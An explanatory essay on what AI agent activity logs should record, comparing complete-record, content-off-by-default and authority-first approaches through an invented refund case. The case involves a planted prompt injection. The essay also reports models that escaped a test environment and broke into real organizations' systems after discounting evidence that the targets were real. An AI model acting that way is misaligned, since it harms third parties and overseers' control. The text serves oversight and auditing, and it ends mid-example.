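# What an AI agent's activity log should record

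## What an AI agent does and what its log can capture

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions through tools. An agent may run on the same model as a chatbot, which replies with text, but its tools let it look up a customer, change a booking, edit a program or send an email. An agent often takes many steps in a row with nobody watching each one. Its activity log is the stored record of what it received, did and produced. Developers read the log when an agent breaks, and managers, auditors and regulators may want it when an agent has cost somebody money or sent private data to the wrong place.

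People disagree about what an AI agent's log should record. The text that passes through an agent takes up a lot of storage and often contains private information, and a developer looking for a bug and an auditor checking who allowed a payment need different things. What a log can record depends on how the agent works, and most agents work in roughly the same way.

### The agent loop

The model in an AI agent only produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money by itself. Ordinary code around the model, called the scaffold or often the harness, assembles the model's inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the scaffold by its jobs, which include controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run may stop. *SkVM* (2026) points out that the agent interacts with the outside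 world only through the scaffold. The scaffold is therefore the natural place to write a log.

The scaffold and the model take turns in a cycle. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer.

Each step starts with the context, which is everything the model will read at that step. In Codex, the context is a list of standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a message about which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any instructions the user keeps on file, the current folder, and finally the user's request. In Bolin's example, the request is to add a diagram to a project's README file. The standing instructions that a developer or deployer supplies ahead of the request are called the system prompt, which can itself have several parts. The scaffold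 in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt from an identity for the agent, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, facts about the environment, behavioural rules and descriptions of special skills. A log could keep all of this word for word, or just the version of each part, the names of the available tools and the time.

Even the whole list omits a little of what the model read. Codex sends its list to OpenAI's servers, which arrange the pieces into the final prompt and supply the text of the top-ranking system message. Whoever runs the scaffold can record what it sent, but only the model's provider can record the rest.

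The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the cycle, or requests a tool call by giving a tool's name and the arguments to run it with. In Bolin's example, the model requests the shell tool with a command that prints the README file. The reply may also contain a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. At this point a log could record the reply, the tool's name and arguments, the model's name and the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). The reasoning is harder to capture. Codex receives it as a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a user can store the block but not read it.

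Next the scaffold runs the call, perhaps after checking whether the agent has permission or asking a person to approve. Some calls only read information, while others have a side effect, a lasting change outside the agent such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, identifies seven points in the loop at which a control system could inspect or stop an agent. It calls the moment when a call crosses the system's boundary the "action commit". Until then the call can be blocked within the system, but afterward somebody has to undo the damage or compensate for it.

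The log could record the call the model requested, the call the scaffold sent, the checks and approvals along the way, and the resulting change in the outside system. These can differ. In the five-plane design, for example, the control system may rewrite the arguments before the commit. Someone else, such as a payment provider, may have the best record of the change in the outside system.

Finally, the scaffold adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Codex puts the same identifier on a call and its result so that a reader can match them, which is useful when an agent could make hundreds of calls to answer one request. The result may be a web page, a database entry or a customer's email, and it joins the same context as the agent's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has planted in the text it reads. A log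 could store each result in full, or only its source, size and time of arrival.

The context grows with every pass, and a model can take in only a limited amount. When the list passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, part of which is again an encrypted block. The model works from the stand-in from then on, so a log that keeps only the latest context no longer contains the earlier messages. The tools can also change during a run, because outside services connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to reach outside tools and data) can alter the list of tools they offer. Finding out what the model received at the fortieth call therefore requires a record of the context at that call, or of every change up to it.

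### An invented case: the refund for order 7713

In a fictional case, Maya, who works in customer support at an online shop, asks an agent to settle a complaint about order 7713, worth $64. The agent reads the order and a note from the customer that contains a planted instruction. It then hands the refund to a second agent, which handles payments. The refund goes out as $640, and an invoice goes by email to an address outside the company. Tom, a supervisor, had approved "refund for order 7713" on a screen that showed no amount. Somebody had edited the system prompt the day before.

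Each of the two agents runs its own loop with its own context. The payment agent works from what the first agent and the scaffold passed to it, which might not include the order, the note or Maya's own words. In some scaffolds, including the one in *Agents' Last Exam*, starting another agent is a tool call, so the handoff would appear in the first agent's log as one call among others.

### Metadata and content, traces and spans

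Content is the text or data that passed through the agents: the customer's note, the order, the arguments of the payment call, the email. Metadata is facts about it, such as the time, the name of the model, the size of a message and whether a call succeeded. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured because the logging software fixes the form of the metadata in advance, while the content is whatever the run produced. When the survey compares logging methods, it does not count a method that stores only identifiers, times and statuses as recording inputs and results.

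The boundary around content can be awkward. In the refund case, the $640 counts as content if it appears in a call's arguments, yet it is the one figure any manager would expect in even the shortest summary.

Engineers commonly store these records as traces and spans. A span records one timed operation, and a trace links the spans from one run. OpenTelemetry is an open standard and toolset for recording what software does, and its documentation page *Traces* describes how the linking works. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time and its own identifier. It also carries the identifier of the trace, which all the spans in the run share, and the identifier of its parent, the span it belongs under. The first span has no parent. A reader can rebuild the whole run as a tree by following the parent identifiers.

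For order 7713, the first span would cover Maya's request. Separate spans below it would cover each model call, reading the order, reading the note, and the handoff. The payment agent's work would appear under the handoff if the scaffold passed the trace identifier to that agent. Otherwise, the shop would have two unconnected traces, and an investigator would have to match them by time or order number.

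Spans also carry a status, and the default value, "unset", means that the operation finished without an error. A $640 refund that goes through would therefore have the same status as a $64 one.

### Fingerprints

A shop that does not want to log a text can log its fingerprint instead, a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from the text. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same value, changing one letter gives a completely different value, and nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the value.

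Suppose the shop logs a fingerprint of the system prompt at every model call. If the fingerprint differs between Monday and Tuesday, the prompt changed. To learn what changed, an investigator needs copies of both prompts, stored elsewhere, and can then use the fingerprints to tell which one was in use at any given call. A plain fingerprint doesn't hide a short text such as a refund amount, because there are only 100,000 possible amounts from one cent to $1,000 and a computer can try them all in well under a second. Mixing a secret value into the computation prevents this.

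Fingerprints can also protect the log itself. If every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, altering an old entry breaks the match with the next one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks four levels of protection, from weakest to strongest: no protection, a log that only allows additions, chained fingerprints, and digital signatures, which let an outsider check the entries without relying on the system that produced them. With chaining alone, a person who controls the whole store could recompute every fingerprint after the altered entry. The five-plane design therefore signs each record as well, and anyone who holds a later record, or a periodic copy of the latest fingerprint, can detect tampering. These protections don't help if the system wrote an incorrect entry or never wrote one.

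### Logs for debugging and logs for holding somebody to account

A developer reads a log to find the step that failed and fix it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the agent's trajectory (the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning steps and tool calls) with the execution traces that programmers have long used to debug ordinary software. The developer knows the system, can often run it again, and can tolerate gaps in the log.

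*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes accountability as requiring a forum that can question whoever is answerable, judge the answer and demand a correction. A log can provide evidence for that process but cannot replace it. The reader may be an auditor who arrives months later, has never seen the system and holds only part of the record. The five-plane design therefore distinguishes audit records from debugging logs. A debugging log contains whatever each programmer chose to write out, with no fixed format or guarantee of completeness. An audit record needs the same fields every time, an entry for every decision, protection against alteration, and enough information in each entry to make sense on its own. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) also separates the two, and adds rules on how long to keep an audit record and who may see it.

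Nian and colleagues give an example of a log that is good enough for debugging but not for an audit. An agent queries customer records and then sends an email, and the log shows both actions. It leaves out that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent retried with changed wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. The auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy or got around it. Nian and colleagues prove that if no relevant entry contains a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds. Suppose the shop required supervisors to see the amount before approving a refund. If the entry held only Tom's name, the time and the word "approved", nobody could tell from it whether that rule had been followed.

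The two kinds of reader want many of the same facts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces so that authorised parties can reconstruct what an agent did. It also asks the companies that deploy agents to protect against tampering, but the rest is close to what someone debugging the agent would want. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), on the security of a widely used agent scaffold, argues that without traces of an agent's decisions, an investigator will struggle to tell a prompt injection from an ordinary mistake. The person assigning blame for the $640 may therefore need the same low-level detail as the person fixing the bug.

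### What an investigator would ask

Nian and colleagues boil an investigation down to what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. For order 7713 that becomes a longer list:

- What exactly did Maya ask for, and did she mention an amount?
- Where did the figure of $640 first appear: in the order data, the note, the handoff or the payment agent's own call?
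- What did the payment system receive, and what did it do?
- What did the planted instruction say, who put it there, and did either agent act on it?
- Which agent sent the invoice, and how did it come by the address?
- On whose authority did the payment agent move the money?
- What did Tom have in front of him when he approved, and did his approval cover any amount at all?
- Who edited the system prompt, what did they change, and which agent ran on the new version?
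- Which model was behind each agent, and did it write any reasoning about the refund?
- Has anybody altered the log since?
- Can the shop still get the money and the invoice back?

How many of these the shop could settle depends on what it kept, and there are three main views on what that should be. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers and deployers to store complete inputs and outputs for the model and every component of the scaffold. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves instructions, inputs and outputs out of the record unless somebody opts in. The third view is that the record should give priority to who allowed an action, what it changed and who can put it right. Shi and DiFranzo lean this way, arguing that a company can have a detailed trace of everything its agent did and still have nobody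 who answers for it.

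## The case for keeping a complete record

Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep the full text unless they have a reason not to, which is the reverse of OpenTelemetry's default. The idea comes from accident investigation. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect detailed reports on accidents and near misses, and aviation investigators trace a crash back from the pilot's error to the supervision and company practices behind it. Nobody can do this with public AI incident databases, which draw on news articles and voluntary submissions and lack the agents' activity logs.

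### Three kinds of cause

The framework treats an incident as the last step in a chain of causes. System factors come from how the agent was built and stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffold. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Contextual factors are specific to a task, such as a vague request, a tool that is down, or a web page with a planted instruction.

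Cognitive errors are mistakes in the run itself, and Ezell and colleagues sort them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. An agent adding payments to a web application might overlook existing code, miss that subscribers pay repeatedly, build its own card form when the payment company offers a safer one, or forget to handle errors. These labels describe what the agent visibly did and don't imply that it has a humanlike mind.

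Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of harm, but system and contextual factors produce them, and the right fix depends on which factor was responsible. If the payment agent sent $640 because of the previous day's edit to the system prompt, the shop should undo the edit. If the customer's note contained an instruction to send $640, the shop needs a way to screen notes. If the agent misplaced a decimal point, a check on amounts may be all the shop can add. The payment system's records would look the same in all three cases.

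### Which records point to which causes

Ezell and colleagues list the information an investigator could ask for and mark the kinds of cause that each item can help to identify. Slightly condensed, the list looks like this:

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | yes | no | no |
| User prompts | no | yes | no |
| Outside information given to the agent | no | yes | no |
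| Logs of scaffold components | yes | no | no |
| Reasoning traces | yes | yes | yes |
| Model's responses and actions | yes | yes | yes |
| Log metadata | yes | yes | yes |
| System documentation, change logs and artifacts | yes | no | no |
| Configuration, and access to the model (mainly for re-running the incident) | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool information, from version number to errors | no | yes | no |

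The marks don't distinguish strong evidence from weak. Metadata gets three marks, the same as reasoning traces, though timestamps alone would seldom explain why an agent sent $640. User prompts get only one, yet nobody can establish that an agent misunderstood a request without knowing the request. Most diagnoses require comparing at least two of these items.

Logging every component, not just the model, can help developers find the cause of a failure. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. In the model's log, the agent would appear to have done nothing about an error. The scaffold's log would show that the error arrived but never reached the model. A developer with only the model's log might replace the model, and the new one would fail in the same way.

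The framework is based on reasoning and has not been tested on real logs. Its one worked example, the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, relies on public information and ends with a list of the records investigators would still need.

### What a company keeps and what it hands over

A complete record does not have to be published in full. For an incident report, Ezell and colleagues ask only for redacted logs, or for the relevant parts that are not sensitive, such as tool results that reveal nothing about the user. The report should also give the exact model and system version, harmless settings such as the temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses words), and a basic description of each tool, including what it collects about the user.

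The company keeps the complete log and should be ready to share more of it if an incident merits investigation. Alongside the text, it keeps timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and a history of changes to the model's training and the scaffold's code. For each tool use, it records what the agent attempted, the result, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after. In severe cases, investigators may need the scaffold's code or access to the same version of the model to re-run the incident.

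Even a perfect copy of everything the model read and wrote would miss some relevant information. For example, when an agent operates a browser, its log consists of snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on agents should contain. Another reason to separate the log from the report, they write, is that an attacker could target a system purely to trigger a report that reveals the victim's secrets.

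### Where the idea came from and who shares it

The proposal grew out of a more cautious one. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed activity logs as one of three ways to keep track of agents, along with identifiers and real-time monitoring. They asked for records of "certain" inputs and outputs, with more detail for riskier agents. A log might contain only summaries or samples, or only actions above some level of significance, although a regulator might require a full record in a high-risk setting. They presented these as options and left the trade-offs open. When Chan and Ezell returned to the subject with Roberts-Gaal in 2025, they made the complete record the default.

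The 2026 Singapore Consensus goes nearly as far. Its list of what developers should log comes from a companion report on agents, which makes auditability one of ten principles. The list includes reasoning traces, which should show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

Rejected plans could matter for order 7713, though a leaner log would almost certainly drop them because nothing came of them. An agent that considered asking Maya about the amount and decided against it failed differently from one that never noticed a discrepancy. A record of rejected plans can help distinguish the two if the written reasoning reflects what drove the action, which it does not always do.

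The Consensus also divides responsibility for logging. Developers build the logging and an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers adapt the logging to their own setting. Whoever coordinates several agents has to keep their records coherent across companies. The principle sets no retention period. The contributors describe the companion report's findings as exploratory.

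Pustozerova and colleagues propose the longest list of what to record: every message between agent and user, all reasoning tokens, all data read and changed, the arguments and responses of each tool call, all messages between agents, and the full delegation chain (the sequence of grants that gave the agent its authority). They worry mainly that manipulated text may be in the context only briefly and disappear when the run ends.

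Official rules call for less than a complete record. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and logs to be kept for at least six months, but as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. An amendment has delayed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. In China, a framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee calls for operators of large model services to log system and user activity. Neither the Act nor the framework clearly obliges a company to store the text of a prompt. Google's guidance on secure agents, cited in the Singapore companion report, comes closer to a complete record, but includes intermediate reasoning only where feasible.

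### Nobody knows in advance which field will matter

When an agent writes a log entry, nobody knows what an investigator will want from it. A company can't recover a field it never recorded, although it can delete unneeded ones later. Running the agent again may not reproduce what happened, because the model may answer differently and the web page, the tool or the model version may have changed. Live monitoring can't replace a complete record either, because, as Chan and colleagues note, a real-time monitor can only catch problems that it recognises immediately.

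Thin logs can also look more complete than they are. Nian and colleagues measure coverage (whether the relevant actions appear in the log) separately from fidelity (whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action). A log that records every database call but omits the queries and the returned data has high coverage but low fidelity.

Experts' lists of what to log are some evidence that the right fields are hard to foresee. A year after Ezell and colleagues published their list, Pustozerova and colleagues added memory reads and writes, trust boundaries and communication between agents. Part of the difference comes from the later list's focus on attacks. Even so, if specialists left things out, an engineer choosing log fields in an afternoon will probably do worse.

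On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own past test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, a model had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations, none of which had noticed. Anthropic could not have stored the runs for this purpose, because it believed the test machines were offline.

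In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic discovered a set of runs that the first search had missed and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used its own model to review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other incidents as severe.

The stored text also helped the company correct its account. The company first said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. Researchers later re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, altering the evidence to see whether the behavior changed. This experiment and other methods led them to conclude that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real. The researchers could not have run the experiment from a summary written in July.

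How long the records were kept mattered as much as how complete they were. The January run came to light more than six months after it happened. A log kept only for the EU's six-month minimum would have been deleted by then, as would inputs and outputs kept for 30 days, which was Anthropic's default in 2025 according to Ezell and colleagues. Pustozerova and colleagues had the same concern about attacks that build up slowly.

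This case is limited as evidence. Nobody read the records for months while the models broke into real systems, and Anthropic says real-time monitoring would have helped surface the problem sooner. A log of network connections, which is far smaller than a transcript, could also have revealed that the machines were online. The full text was more important for working out why the models carried on. Anthropic was also storing tests of its own models, on infrastructure with no access to customer data, and could re-run the models whenever it liked. A shop that rents its model from a provider and handles customers' letters is in a much weaker position.

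Keeping a field in the log is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that somebody later needs to investigate a given run, *q* is the chance that the field settles the matter, *V* is the value of settling it, and *c* is the cost of keeping the field for one run, including the risk of a leak. In Anthropic's first search, *p* was 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. When the harm is a break-in at another company, *V* is large enough to justify a good deal of storage even at those odds. If one refund in 23,500 went wrong by $576, as order 7713 did, a complete record that always recovered the money would be worth about 2.5 cents a run. Storage may well cost less than that, but the risk of holding every customer's letter for years may cost more.

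Some fields are also more likely to matter than others, even if nobody knows in advance which one will. Anybody at the shop could have predicted that the amount, the approver and the recipient's address would be important. The table of causes is itself a prediction about which records will be useful. Text from outside and the agent's response to it are much harder to anticipate. The case for a complete record is therefore strong for rare, severe failures of a kind nobody has seen before, and weaker for routine mistakes, where a short list of well-chosen fields would probably provide most of the information needed.

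### What it costs

Storage is the easier burden to reduce. A log that copies each input in full stores the early messages again at every call. If every call adds *k* tokens, *n* calls produce *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of stored input, compared with *k* × *n* for a log that stores only what is new. With 100 calls and 2,000 new tokens each time, the full copies take 10.1 million tokens and the smaller log takes 200,000. The smaller log loses no information as long as it also records each time the scaffold shortens or rewrites the context. Pustozerova and colleagues say a version number is enough for an outside data source that has versions, but the log needs a full copy if the source has none or the agent can write to it.

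Privacy is a harder obstacle to keeping a complete record. Ezell and colleagues concede that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent a company from keeping or sharing some logs, and that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that such agreements may make a fuller investigation impossible, but suggest that strict rules about which customers qualify could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse.

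Replacing names with codes doesn't solve this, because the customer's note may contain a name and address. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. It adds that deployers may not be able to monitor everything users put into the context, so a complete record may not always be possible. Chan and colleagues worry about surveillance, because an agent's records reveal more about a person as the agent takes over more of what that person does. They would limit both collection and access, using summary statistics where those are enough and releasing identifiable records only to people who show a compelling need.

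A complete log is also worth stealing. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens in their list, and anyone who steals a log of working tokens can use them. In some of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, agents had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript and held the others back to protect the victims. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends protected storage and strict access control, but also selective logging, which directly conflicts with keeping a complete record.

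Ezell and colleagues try to reduce these drawbacks by limiting how long logs are kept. A company would store complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation required it. It could keep them longer from the start for agents that help with financial decisions, make purchases through users' accounts or read weapons-related material. This seems a sensible compromise, but someone must judge beforehand which settings are dangerous, and that judgment can be wrong. Anthropic notes, for example, that a test range containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk.

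## The case for leaving content out by default

OpenTelemetry leaves text out of the log by default and lets whoever runs the agent decide whether to include it. Its reasons are that the text is sensitive and often large, and that storing it can be expensive and can conflict with privacy rules. It also notes that a company may want to give different people access to operational data and to user data. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts as long as users could turn this off.

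People who write logging libraries have good reason to be cautious. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) shows that a developer can add this logging to a program with one line of code. The library runs inside programs its writers will never see, and they can't tell whether the text it handles is a question about the weather or a patient's medical history. The company that deploys the agent knows, so it makes sense for the company to be the one that switches capture on. Ezell and colleagues address their advice to these companies, so the two sides disagree partly about who should have to act.

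### What the log contains without the text

For each model call, OpenTelemetry's standard fields include the provider, the model requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens, the reason the model stopped, the type of any error, and settings such as the temperature. For each tool call, they include the tool's name and an identifier. OpenTelemetry leaves out messages, system prompts, tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls unless someone opts in.

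For order 7713, this log would show that one agent read the order and the note and handed over to another, which called the refund tool. It would also show which agent sent the email, how long each step took, and that nothing returned an error. That is enough to track costs, spot a slow service or catch an agent stuck in a loop. The refund amount, $640, would be missing because it is an argument of the refund call.

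### The danger of a complete log

A shop already holds most of what a complete log would contain, but in separate systems, each with its own access rules. Addresses are in the order database, card payments are in the payment system, and complaints are in the support inbox. An agent that works across these systems combines their contents, and a complete log keeps the result. Greptime, which sells a database for this kind of data, warns that anyone with access to the traces can see text recorded on spans. An engineer without access to the payment system could therefore read some of its data in the log.

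A log that records content collects more than personal data. An agent that reads a configuration file copies any password in it into the log, and a coding agent's log can contain much of a company's source code. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of the standard fields, warns that messages are likely to contain personal information and that tool arguments and results may be sensitive. The log for order 7713 would also preserve the planted instruction, and any AI tool that later searched the logs would read it.

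Deleting unneeded text later doesn't undo a leak, so keeping too much can be as permanent a mistake as keeping too little. Deletion can also miss copies. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured what eight agent frameworks (ready-made scaffolds) left on disk after a run. In the files left by one of them, LangGraph, passages from the input files appeared about eight times on average. If a customer asks the shop to delete a letter, the shop has to find every copy.

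The setting that turns on content capture can also be a risk. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ignore settings in a project's own files that would turn on telemetry, choose where it goes or capture content. Otherwise, a developer who opened a stranger's project could unknowingly send prompts to that stranger.

### How much text a long run produces

Resending the whole history at every step quickly increases token use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied eight models on 500 programming problems, using a scaffold that carried the full history forward unchanged. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, mainly because of the repeated input.

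The earlier calculation for 100 calls left out the instructions and tool definitions that the agent also resends. If these take up *s* tokens and every call after the first adds *k* more, a log of full copies stores *n* × *s* + *k* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* calls, and a log of only the new parts stores *s* + *k* × (*n* − 1). With *s* = 10,000, *k* = 2,000 and about four bytes per token, the totals are:

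| Calls in the run | Full input copied every time | Only the new part stored | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 MB | 0.1 MB | 7 |
| 50 | 11.8 MB | 0.4 MB | 27 |
| 100 | 43.6 MB | 0.8 MB | 52 |
| 200 | 167 MB | 1.6 MB | 102 |

A company that does a thousand runs a day, each with 100 calls, would accumulate about 16 TB of logs a year if it stored full copies and about 0.3 TB if it left out the repeats.

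Real systems can do worse than this. Yu and colleagues had agents reread a 2 KB status file 200 times, about 400 KB of reading. LangGraph, which saved the whole message history at every step, left 323 MB on disk. Frameworks that kept a limited part of the history left 1.4 to 36.4 MB. The researchers also measured a supply-chain quoting system in production, where one task left 131 MB, of which only 2.6 MB was finished work. The median task left 715 KB, so a small number of long runs took up most of the space.

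Storing each block of text once, under its fingerprint, solves most of this. When Yu and colleagues did so, the files shrank by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and a reader could reconstruct the conversations as well as before. *How Laminar compresses agent traces by 20x* (Robert, 2026) describes a commercial version in which each span holds a list of fingerprints and the software reassembles the messages when someone opens the trace. Robert estimates that a 50-call run near a model's context limit would otherwise take about 160 MB, but this assumes that every call is near the limit. A context growing evenly up to the limit would take about half as much. Robert also says that the unique text can't exceed the size of one call's input, but it can if the scaffold shortens the context during the run, because the log then has to keep both the old messages and their replacement.

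Size is therefore a good reason to avoid storing the same text repeatedly, but a weak reason to leave it out altogether. At an illustrative two cents per gigabyte a month, even the 16 TB would cost only about $320 a month to keep. Monitoring services may charge far more, although Honeycomb, which sells one, argues that this telemetry can't grow out of control because customers have already paid for every model call in it. Yu and colleagues worry less about the cost of disks than about the obligations that come with keeping data. Cost can still affect an investigation. Robert blames it for companies keeping traces for 7 days instead of 90, and Anthropic discovered one of its incidents more than six months after it happened.

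### Where to put the text

OpenTelemetry offers application developers a choice of three patterns:

- Record no instructions, inputs or outputs. This is the default.
- Record the text on the spans. This suits situations where the volume is manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the trace storage complies with them, such as testing before release.
- Store the text elsewhere and record a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this in production when volume is a concern or the data is sensitive, because the outside store can have its own access controls.

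For the outside store, OpenTelemetry describes a hook, which is company code that receives the messages before the logging software writes them out. The hook can upload the text, and can edit it first, for example to remove names. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money, but the hook should run even for the traces they discard. When a span is discarded, its reference to the stored text is lost too, so the store needs its own record of which run each text belongs to.

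The references have no common format yet, and the document still has a "TODO" where one should be. But the Python library in OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI Instrumentation* can already upload prompts and replies to a chosen location and write their addresses on the span.

### Full copies, fingerprints and pointers

A log can hold the text itself, its fingerprint, or a pointer to a copy somewhere else. Each of these lets an investigator prove different things later:

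| What the log holds | What it can prove later | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Exactly what the agent read or wrote, if nobody could alter the log | Control over who sees the text, and easy deletion |
| Fingerprint | Whether a text that somebody produces is identical to the original, and whether two calls used the same text | The text itself, and any sign of what changed |
| Pointer | What the text was, as long as the store still has it and nobody has changed it | Everything but an address, once the store deletes the text |
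| Pointer and fingerprint | What the text was, and that nobody has changed it since | The text, once the store deletes it, though the log can still confirm a surviving copy |

Some content may be missing even from a log set to record all of it. By default, Claude Code cuts values off at 60 KB and marks the cut, and other monitoring systems also have limits.

A fingerprint is most useful when somebody else has the text. If the support inbox still holds the customer's note, the shop can show that the agent read that version. If the agent read a web page that has since changed, the shop can tell only that the page is different now. Robert points out that reordering a message's fields also changes its fingerprint, even though the content is the same, so Laminar sorts the fields before computing it.

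Yu and colleagues warn that, unless a company mixes in a secret value, fingerprints can also reveal that two customers sent the same text. Keeping one copy for many runs also makes deletion harder, because removing one run's pointer leaves the text in place for the others. Yu and colleagues recommend a separate store for each client organization and a count of how many records still use each text, so that the store deletes a text once no record uses it.

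A pointer with a fingerprint is probably the best choice for most text. One of OpenTelemetry's Python packages already combines the two for system prompts. It uses the SHA-256 fingerprint as the name of the uploaded file and skips the upload if the file exists. Combining them also helps when a company chains its log entries to detect tampering. Deleting a customer's note from inside a chained entry would break the chain. If the entry holds only a pointer and a fingerprint, the shop can delete the note from storage without breaking the chain.

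### The text an investigator needs

But if the shop accepted the default, someone trying to find out why the refund was $640 would have only metadata, which can't show what Maya asked for, what the planted instruction said or where the wrong figure first appeared. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, acknowledges in its *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide* that debugging a bad answer usually means reading the actual prompt and reply, but it still advises leaving capture off by default in production.

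The default also affects automated checks. Fiddler sells software that can score Claude Code users' prompts for safety, but with capture off, it scores the word "REDACTED" instead. A company that missed this would collect a safety score for every request without any of the prompts having been checked.

Keeping the text in an outside store is the best answer to the objection. An engineer looking into a slow refund sees only the trace, while an investigator with permission can follow the pointer and read the text. The shop can also keep the metadata for five years, for example, and the letters for one.

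This is a large concession, because a company that sends all its text to a separate store has a complete record. Ezell and colleagues accept redaction and limits on how long logs are kept, so the two positions are fairly close in production. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens when nobody makes a decision. Tighter access to the store lets fewer people and programs reach the text, but a thief who gets in still finds everything in one place.

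### What companies do

External storage only helps companies that set it up before something goes wrong, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many do. Greptime, which sells a product for this purpose, claims that most teams end up using external storage in production, but gives no numbers.

The defaults of individual products are easier to check. Claude Code sends no traces unless somebody turns them on, and even then it hides prompts, tool inputs and tool content, each of which has its own setting. Anthropic says Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, takes the same approach, exporting only metadata unless somebody enables content capture. But Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, reports that Cowork exports full details automatically. Anthropic's documentation is probably more reliable, though the behavior may have changed between versions.

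"Metadata only" still includes some private information. According to Anthropic, Cowork always exports users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders, and error messages, which can repeat part of the request that caused them.

Text left out of the exported log can also still be available elsewhere. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a separate service that lets organizations fetch full session transcripts, including prompts, responses and tool activity. This resembles OpenTelemetry's third pattern, with Anthropic running the store.

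Agent frameworks often keep the text too. Yu and colleagues set up each of the eight frameworks to save sessions as its documentation describes, and six left files from which a reader could reconstruct the conversation history exactly. A shop that used one of these could have a log without content and a complete copy of Maya's conversation in a database file on the same server. That file might be the only record of where the $640 came from, but it would also hold customers' letters that nobody had thought to protect.

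## The case for recording authority and outcomes first

Even if the shop had kept every word its two agents read and wrote, it might not know what Tom saw before approving the refund, because the approval screen may not have been in either agent's context. The text might also leave out which version of the refund rules applied that day, or whether Tom had the authority to approve $640.

People who want to record authority and outcomes first start from these missing facts. Someone disputing an action will usually ask who allowed it, under what rule, and what changed as a result, so they want the log to answer those questions whatever else it holds. For order 7713, an entry might look like this:

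- Request: Maya, "settle the complaint about order 7713"
- Approval: Tom, "refund for order 7713", no amount shown
- Rule: refund policy, version 12, no refund above the price of the order ($64)
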